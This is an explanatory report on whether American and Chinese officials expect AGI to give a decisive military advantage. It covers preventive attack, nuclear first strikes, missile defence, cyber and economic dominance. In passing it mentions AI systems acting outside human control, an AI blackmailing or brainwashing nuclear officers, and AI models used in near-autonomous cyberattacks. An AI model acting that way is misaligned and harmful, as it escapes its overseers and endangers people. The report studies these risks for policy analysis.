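# Do US and Chinese national security officials believe AGI would give a decisive military advantage?

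## What is a decisive military advantage, and why does belief in it matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and since about 2024 a growing body of writing has treated it as a possible cause of war between the two countries. Roughly, the argument is that the first state to have AGI, or the more powerful systems that might soon follow it, would gain a military lead that no rival could counter. A rival that expected this would have a reason to destroy the programme before it succeeded, so the race might lead to fighting before any state had won it.

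That reasoning assumes that leaders in Washington and Beijing expect AGI to be decisive, and expect it strongly enough to take great risks. Many engineers and essayists do expect this, but presidents, Party leaders, generals and intelligence chiefs may or may not. Technical argument alone cannot show what these leaders believe, because they may overestimate or underestimate the technology.

### The terms

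Definitions of AGI vary in ways that affect the military question. Burdette and Demelash (2025) use roughly the meaning given above in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND Corporation (a US research institute that does much of its work for the government). LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. This is an economic test that doesn't involve weapons. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses a more demanding definition in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). By his definition, AGI can also improve itself and create new applications on its own, and forecasts of explosive growth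 and transformed armies come from this extra ability. Two officials who both expect AGI soon could therefore mean anything from very good office software to a new industrial revolution.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration's "Super Intelligence", its label since 2026 for all AI, is something else.)

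A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm any rival, including nuclear powers, at an acceptable cost. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China today, but is not willing to lose a major city to do so. As long as China keeps a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, better drones and hacking give the United States an edge in a limited war but little more.

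Katzke and Futerman therefore set two conditions. The new capability must arrive in a rapid leap, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and it must break nuclear deterrence. They tie the idea to superintelligence because the case for AGI is weaker. AGI might strengthen a country mainly through diffusion, meaning its wide practical use across an economy or military, and the country that spreads it best need not be the one that built it first. An official can therefore believe that AGI is enormously important without believing that reaching it before China would be decisive.

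Decisive strategic advantage is a broader concept than decisive military advantage, covering any lead, military or otherwise, that lets one actor dominate all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country might gain this advantage by outgrowing every other economy, and acquire the weapons later.

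Writers disagree about the losses a state would suffer in using such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctrine in which the winner neutralises its opponents with little or no loss to itself. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a state's ability to get its way from the losses it would suffer in doing so. A state could be nearly certain of getting its way and still suffer heavy losses, for instance if a few enemy warheads survived its attack.

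A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack comes when the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. The literature on AI often confuses the two. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call an attack on an unfinished project "preemptive", though it is preventive by these definitions. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not. The possible means range from missile strikes on data centres to cyberattacks, quiet sabotage and the assassination of researchers, so a preventive attack need not look like the start of a war.

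### Why a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one

Mueller argues that the AI race would lead to a war only if two conditions were met. The competition must make some leader want to use force, whether from insecurity, hubris or confusion, and deterrence must then fail because that leader judges an attack worth its risks. Both are judgements that people make with the information they have, so in Mueller's view stability depends less on how fast AGI is approaching and what it will do than on what decision-makers expect.

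Belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage could lead to conflict even if it is false. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. Even if he is right, a Chinese leader who disagrees might see an American lead opening, expect it to leave China defenceless, and order sabotage while there is still time. Fearon's argument could prevent this only if it reached the leader and was persuasive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Patell and Guest base a policy proposal on this point. They think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage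 is possible, but still want the United States to consider reassuring its rivals.

Leaders could also underestimate AGI. If it really were decisive but no one in power thought so, no one would attack because of it, and the losing side would discover the mistake late. Delaney thinks something like this could happen in China, where a larger share of influential people than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more moderately that war between great powers would limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Policymakers who accept that argument have little reason for secrecy or a headlong race.

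What officials believe depends partly on the facts. Delaney expects Beijing's view to stay near the truth because Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely. Spies can report what a model does today, but, as Delaney concedes, it is far harder for them to learn how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power, which is what a leader would most need to know.

Burdette and Demelash use a framework of four variables to explain how such expectations could lead to an attack. The first is the expected shift in the balance of power, especially its size, speed and duration. The second is how well the available methods of attack would work, and the third is what drawbacks they would have. The fourth is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, and here they include the possibility that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without using force. A leader has to estimate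 all four, since none can be measured by testing an AI model.

Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of preventive attack are highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. If AGI spreads slowly, the pressure eases, because a state that is behind thinks it has time to catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the study in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that future conflict over AI likely comes down to whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced of the technology's power. His conclusion goes further than the study, in which Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Belief raises that probability, but a leader would still have to think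 that force could stop the rival without starting a general war that caused the ruin the attack was meant to prevent.

The study also found that preventive war seemed more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one, contrary to the usual picture of a lagging state attacking the leader. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows it can be built and may have new means of attack. American beliefs would therefore still matter if the United States won the race, perhaps more than before. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this result but refers to preventive "attacks" instead of "war", a sensible change because many of the options fall short of war.

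### Five beliefs at once

Spelled out, the case for attacking a rival's programme asks a leader to believe five things:

1. *AGI is near.* A leader who puts it thirty years off has more pressing business. Forecasts have shortened quickly. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect it before the 2030s, and allowed more than a few years after that for armies and economies to absorb it.
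2. *It is decisive.* It would overcome nuclear deterrence, or come close enough to put the state's survival in doubt.
3. *The first mover keeps the lead.* A fast follower, a state that lets a rival reach a technology first and then copies and applies it, has no wish to destroy the laboratory it is copying from. Mueller thinks China's leaders might well choose this course.
4. *The rival is close and hostile.* It will get there soon and would use the advantage to coerce or conquer. Chinese leaders might doubt even Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI that a private American laboratory had built.
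5. *An attack would work at a bearable cost.* It would set the rival back far enough to matter, without bringing on a worse disaster.

Suppose a leader is 70% sure of each of the five beliefs. If the beliefs are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The leader should then think the whole case is probably wrong, even though each belief is probably right. To reach even odds, the leader would need to be about 87% sure of each belief. A quotation in which an official predicts AGI within a few years therefore shows that the official holds one of the five beliefs, but not whether they hold the other four.

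The five beliefs are not independent, though, and most of the links between them raise their joint probability. Leaders who believe that AGI is near tend also to believe that it would be decisive and that the lead would last, a combination Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. The doctrine rests on the premise that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress accelerates, a small lead widens, and the leading state can turn the same research capacity to weapons. A leader who accepts this premise will hold all three beliefs, while one who rejects it may hold none of them. If a leader is 70% sure of the premise and the three beliefs stand or fall with it, their joint probability is 70%, compared with 34% if they were independent. The probability of all five is then 34%, double the first answer.

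A leader who is sure that the advantage would be decisive (the second belief) also needs little separate evidence of malice to expect hostility (the fourth). A state with an unanswerable lead could break any promise it had made while gaining that lead, since nobody would be able to punish it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, treats this as an especially severe case of what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a war but one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change as power grows and officials come and go, so even if America is sincerely peaceful today, it may not be once it holds the advantage.

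Which losses count as "bearable" also depends on what a leader expects to happen without an attack. The worse that future looks, the greater the losses the leader will accept to avoid it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, where strategic desperation led to a disastrous war, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race could feel similarly desperate.

Some of these beliefs make others less likely. The closer two programmes are, the easier it may be for one to copy the other, and the less likely either lead is to last. A rival hostile enough to exploit AGI is also hostile enough to retaliate hard, which makes attacking it more dangerous. Depending on how the beliefs are related, five beliefs held at 70% each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 70%. The 17% is a reference point, and a leader's real figure depends on how that leader thinks the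 beliefs are related.

Delaney has published a chain of this kind about superintelligence. He or she estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States develops it, a 60% chance that China would then attack or sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require that, because the second and third figures already assume that the earlier steps hold. The first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese interference. That seems hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's low probability, although they were estimating war, while Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage.

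Unlike Delaney's figures, the 17% measures how likely a leader thinks the case for attack is to be right, not how likely the leader is to attack. A leader who thinks the case is 17% likely to be right might attack if national survival seemed to be at stake, and one who thinks it is 70% likely to be right might hold back because of the immediate consequences.

### Who holds the belief, and what would show it

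A country's national security establishment consists of its leaders, defence and foreign-policy officials, armed forces and intelligence agencies, along with the advisers and institutes around them. Only a handful of these people are decision-makers, who could order an attack or a national AGI programme. They are the president and a small circle of senior officials in the United States, and Xi Jinping and the top of the Communist Party in China. Most writing on AGI and war comes from people who are not decision-makers in either country.

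*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players debated what to recommend to the president, with someone playing the national security adviser. Players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, and later that an American company claimed to have already achieved it and wanted government support. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. The belief therefore affected the advice in the exercise, but no player had to give the order, and a real president could have ignored the advice. The players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI offered a durable first-mover advantage, a sign that the question was unsettled among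 people who work on it professionally.

Company heads are not part of the national security establishment, though writers often treat their views as if they were the establishment's. LawAI writes in a commentary that "many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive", but the leader it cites is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Foreign governments may also fail to make the distinction. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of a private firm's capabilities extending those of the American state. A chief executive's essay can therefore change Beijing's view of Washington's plans, even if it reveals very little about them.

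A reasonable test of evidence for a belief is how much someone would have to sacrifice to produce it without holding the belief. International relations scholars call such evidence a costly signal. Patell and Guest give the example of a state that mobilises troops in a crisis, where others learn something from the expense that they could not learn from a speech. By this test, slogans are the weakest evidence, followed by advisory reports, signed policy, budgets, and finally costly or risky action, which is the strongest. Audience, money and secrecy distort all of these in different ways.

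Slogans are weak evidence of what officials believe. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is consistent with a belief in military dominance, a belief in commercial dominance, or no particular belief at all, and it is aimed at voters and investors as much as at Beijing. Commercial incentives make public claims harder to interpret, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to talk up AGI to attract investment, and Mueller observes that the US government has a relatively small voice beside theirs. Silence is also weak evidence of disbelief, because a government that did believe in a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep quiet to avoid alarming its rival. Mueller advises Washington to avoid overselling AGI for this same reason.

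An advisory report gives reasons that others can check, but its writers are not responsible for the results, and they write for busy legislators and officials, who are more likely to remember a bold proposal. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but Katzke and Futerman judged soon afterwards that the idea had not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy. Funding also affects what gets written. RAND's programme on the geopolitics of AGI draws partly on gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they may still influence which questions it studies. Writers who have seen secret intelligence cannot publish it, and those who have not seen it are guessing at what officials know.

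Signed policy is stronger evidence of what officials believe because it binds agencies and because officials have usually argued over its wording. Those arguments also make it less reliable, since the phrases that survive may be the ones each department can interpret differently. The public text has to satisfy allies, rivals and industry, companies lobby over the parts they will have to obey, and the operative instructions may be in a classified annex.

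Governments must choose between spending on AI and spending on other things, but their budgets rarely show what they expect AI to become. Patell and Guest mention the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign of military interest. Those awards would make sense whether the Pentagon expected superintelligence or wanted better software. Ministers and contractors also announce totals to impress, and published accounts leave out secret spending. In the United States, private investment makes budgets even harder to interpret, since the government might fund no AGI programme of its own simply because companies are already paying for several.

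The strongest evidence of belief is action that involves sacrifice or risk, such as giving up trade, straining an alliance, sabotaging a laboratory or moving forces. Even then, the motive can be hard to identify. A measure that hurts a rival's AI sector may serve only a general wish to stay ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence, and firms that gain or lose from the measure will have lobbied over its terms. States also stage displays to mislead each other. Delaney retells the story that the Soviet Union had the same fighter planes circle back and fly over a parade again so that foreign observers would overcount them. Secrecy is a bigger problem for this kind of evidence than for any other, because a government would try hardest to hide its riskiest acts, and the victim of a subtle cyberattack might never learn who was behind it. Restraint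 doesn't prove disbelief either, since a state wholly convinced that superintelligence would be decisive might leave its rival's data centres alone because it expected to get there first.

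## What could AGI do for a military, and would it be decisive?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that makes perhaps the best-known case for a decisive advantage. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is about superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner thinks could follow AGI within months. In his scenario, billions of automated scientists would then work on weapons and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

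Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's equipment was some 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and the coalition won with equipment it had already bought and trained with. Aschenbrenner responds to the nuclear objection by arguing that the leading country could destroy a rival's deterrent before the rival used it.

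Jim Mitre of RAND gave senators a more cautious version in March 2025, when he testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), drew on a paper he wrote with a colleague, Joel Predd. The first problem on their list is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its first owner a large advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate by cyber means. The victim would still have its missiles, so even this falls well short of what Aschenbrenner describes.

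Mitre also warned of a slower shift in the balance of power. This part of his testimony gives less reason to race, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A senator could have left the hearing worried about a sudden breakthrough or about slow adoption, which call for different policies. The other three problems are amateurs building weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself.

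Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four capabilities that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI: offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences that make a country invulnerable even to a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an enemy's political system. He does not endorse these claims.

James Fearon's essay in the same collection is the fullest reply, covering everything from current models to superintelligence. Fearon writes that if enthusiasts may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence is conceivable and there is nothing to discuss. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and proposes starting from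 what no intelligence could do. For example, it could not predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, or whether a war will break out in a given year, because it could not get enough of the necessary information.

### A disarming nuclear strike

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy submarines at sea, launchers on the road, bombers that may be in the air and warheads in deep storage, all at nearly the same time. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones to cross the border undetected and sabotage the rest.

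Suppose the target has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The attacker would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each launcher to have a 50% chance of destroying all 100, and about a 99.95% chance per launcher to have a 95% chance of destroying them all.

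Treating the attacks as independent is a strong assumption, because the same satellites, software and communications would guide all of them. Most of the attacks would succeed or fail together, depending on whether those shared systems worked. The table keeps the 95% figure for each launcher and varies only how correlated the failures are.

| How failures occur | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | The bad outcome |
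|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 0.6% | Between 1 and 10 survive (98% chance) |
| Partly together: tracking fails one time in ten | 5 | 55% | About 45 survive (10% chance) |
| Entirely together | 5 | 95% | All 100 survive (5% chance) |

(In the middle row, the attacker destroys each launcher with 99.5% reliability when tracking works and 54.5% when it fails.)

Correlation therefore raises the odds of a perfect strike, but it also makes the remaining risk far worse. A planner could learn which row applies only by rehearsing the attack against the real target. Fearon's main argument is that nobody can test a plan that joins thousands of uncertain steps, so he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chances. The defender can also influence which row applies by hiding its weapons in several unrelated ways, which makes it unlikely that one breakthrough exposes them all.

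Using decoys and moving launchers at random would both lower the 95%. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book Fearon draws on, argues that if the defender uses enough deception, it may be impossible for any computer to combine the readings of so many sensors into one reliable picture. If the oceans did become transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve a first strike's odds of success against today's forces, but expects the threatened state to adapt.

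An attack might be too fast for the victim to respond in time. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on a personal blog, describes an attacker who knows where all the victim's nuclear forces are except a handful of submarines. Missiles fired from near the coast or from orbit could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. Missile defence would then intercept any missiles launched by the surviving forces.

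That combination is harder to answer than a first strike alone. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, with independent failures and one warhead on each, a defence that stops 90% of the warheads fired back raises the chance that none gets through from 0.6% to 61%. A defence that stops 99% raises it to 95%. With three warheads on each missile, the chances are 26% and 86%. Showing that the first strike and the defence would each be imperfect therefore does not show that the two together would fail. But the calculation assumes a defence that stops 90% or 99% of nuclear warheads, which no country has.

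### Near-perfect missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that such a defence is possible, since the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. The remaining 1% is three missiles, which is tolerable if they carry conventional explosives but could destroy three cities if they carry nuclear warheads. His more serious argument is that if robots built robot factories, the leading state could make thousands of interceptors for every missile aimed at it.

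Fearon considers perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike, because the other side can design around it. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects the defence has to track. A desperate state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by leaving underwater drones near a port or by smuggling in small devices, as smugglers already do with huge quantities of drugs entering the United States despite great efforts to stop them. Worry about American missile defence, which is far from perfect, already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to cross oceans.

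These countermeasures would preserve deterrence, so Fearon's argument gives a state good reason not to expect victory. But they would also be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody can recall after launch would make accidents and misjudgements more likely, and Fearon concedes that the arms race needed to restore a secure deterrent could be dangerous as well as costly.

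### Cyberattack on command systems

A state could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The standard protection is an air gap, which keeps the system disconnected from outside networks. Fearon proposes much stricter air gaps around nuclear command, with strong encryption and paper tables of random codes to protect the necessary radio links. He also points out that a disabled command system can recover. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered, which would involve all the difficulties of a physical first strike.

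Air gaps can fail, as they did when Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. An AI might also gain access by manipulating people. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, except that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He is more dismissive of mass political manipulation, which is on Mueller's list. The idea that an AI could make a huge majority believe whatever its owner wished seems fanciful to him, and he expects more distrust and division instead.

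Of all the mechanisms, cyberattack has the most new evidence. The security firm Irregular found that frontier models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn, according to Just Security (2026). At RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made such skills far more widely available. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used technology from the company Anthropic against roughly 30 Western targets with little human supervision, and that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview later found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking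 countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

That is still far from a decisive weapon. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that states have used cyberattacks almost entirely for tactical purposes because attackers struggled to predict the effects, work within rules of secrecy and find enough experts. He expects AI to expand the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of experts. But an attacker on nuclear command has to be sure of the effect, and having more hackers doesn't provide that certainty. The RAND result is also evidence against a monopoly, since if novices can pick up a skill from an AI agent, rivals can too. The same systems that find flaws can also help defenders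 repair them.

Cyber power may matter more in a conventional war. Fearon says a state that could find all the intruders in its own networks while blinding its enemy's command could gain a large advantage, at least briefly, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides have penetrated each other's systems, neither can trust its equipment to work in a war, and he thinks this might make both a little more reluctant to attack.

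### Mass autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones and armies of robots. Fearon has no doubt that such weapons would change battles. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. But Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance would make that deadlier. A nuclear power that is losing to drones and robots on the battlefield can also still destroy some of the invader's cities, and it is most likely to do so when the invader approaches its capital.

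Small drones might do more as part of a first strike. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked several airfields. Fearon cites the raid to support his argument about smuggled bombs, because it shows how hard it is for a large country to keep weapons out. The raid also supports Aschenbrenner's scenario, because the drones hit long-range bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy, and drones couldn't attack a submarine on patrol in the same way.

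### Explosive economic growth

Economic growth is the slowest route to dominance. Aschenbrenner considers rates in the tens of percent a year plausible, and a country growing that fast would leave other economies far behind within a decade. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND paper, is the most careful attempt to work out when this might happen. Its model gives one of two economic blocs a head start of between three months and two years and follows both for twenty years, tracking the gaps between them in AI technology, how widely they use it, and hardware. Left alone, most gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also feed one another, since wide use produces experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when this feedback is strong enough to keep the gap growing.

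Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening at the end but averaged only about 30%. Of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. Where capital could move quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month start to 62% with a two-year start.

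Sytsma rightly doesn't present the "half" as a forecast. It depends heavily on the range of assumptions. Sytsma drew the yearly rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so the gap was self-reinforcing from the start in five runs out of eight. The +0.50 comes from multiplying recent software progress (about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale) by 3 for the extra speed of automated research, by a half because only some software progress counts, and by a quarter for the share of the gain that rivals fail to copy. Nobody has measured that last share, and the product would be zero if rivals copied everything, so the model cannot settle the argument about copying.

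A summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that the model tracks gaps in income, not in military power. Fearon considers this distinction crucial. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and ultimately of its economy. He compares war between great powers in that period to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may outbid the richer one. The American economy is already several hundred times the size of North Korea's, a bigger gap than Sytsma's threshold, yet Washington has not been able to disarm North Korea.

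Extreme wealth could still make the other mechanisms more plausible. At Sytsma's threshold, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on it each year, enough to buy a great many interceptors. But this would take years, and the rival would see it happening and have time to build more warheads.

### How long would a lead last?

Aschenbrenner himself gives a strong reason to doubt that a lead would last. He says security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. China might even reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite conclude that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But a thief would still need enough chips to run what it stole, and in Sytsma's model,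 hardware can protect a leader after the technology has spread.

A state with no leading AI laboratory can obtain advanced models without stealing them, because several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

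Estimates of the American lead over China are also in months. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier that spring. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one test of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American officials had relied on might be gone.

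The gap was wider in cyber, the skill with the most obvious military use. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. That advantage may not last long either. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has comparable cyber models or will have them in a little under a year.

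Some reports measure the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, a state newspaper, 2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because a few points on a test could represent weeks of work or a year. Estimates in months depend on the method. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, laboratories release models in jumps, so the estimate depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or the one just below. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. The United States probably still leads, by somewhere between a few months and most of a year, and by more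 in cyber operations than in everyday use.

Armed forces buy and absorb equipment much more slowly than that. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and, as Fearon says, a thousand small decisions by organisations that want different things. He suspects the greatest military benefit of AGI might go to whichever country uses it to repair its arms industry, a task that would depend more on government than on AI. A seven-month lead would end before the first factory opened, unless AI also sped up building the factories. Aschenbrenner's examples of what could give an advantage within months need little manufacturing: superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and biological weapons.

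### Where the experts still disagree

Much of the argument depends on whether the rapid leap that Katzke and Futerman require will happen. If automated research compresses decades into a year or two, Fearon's countermeasures could lag behind, because decoys, new submarines and hardened networks also have to go through slow procurement. He admits that a defender's time to adapt could matter, at least in conventional war. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's dated forecasts, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which is a reason to take the technical trends seriously but not evidence about submarines.

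Another disagreement is over whether an advantage that could win only a limited war should count as decisive. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by using AGI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific. An admiral responsible for those forces could reasonably call that advantage decisive and still agree with everything Fearon says about nuclear weapons.

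Writers also disagree about how small a chance of decisive advantage is worth acting on. Fearon thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack, and guesses that few leaders would gamble on a first strike just because their odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage a serious danger to the United States, and would rather make the US AI industry hard to cripple. Aschenbrenner shares their uncertainty about Chinese intentions and capabilities but favors racing, because he thinks the free world might not survive losing.

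## Why did a congressional commission call for an AGI Manhattan Project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advised Congress to start a national programme to race for AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted it to monitor both China and the executive branch. The party leaders in the House and Senate choose the twelve members, three each. The commission usually holds six hearings a year and then sends Congress a report with recommendations. Its members can only advise, so they can't pass laws, fund programmes or give the Pentagon orders. The commission has a reputation for being generally hardline on China, according to *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations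 of Annual China Report*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts AGI first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners considered most important. It recommends that Congress create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it. The original Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill certain government orders first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

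The commission defines AGI as matching or exceeding humans in every cognitive domain, but also requires it to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first standard is close to the usual meaning of AGI, and the second is closer to superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that nobody could tell from this definition when the project had succeeded.

### The evidence in the report

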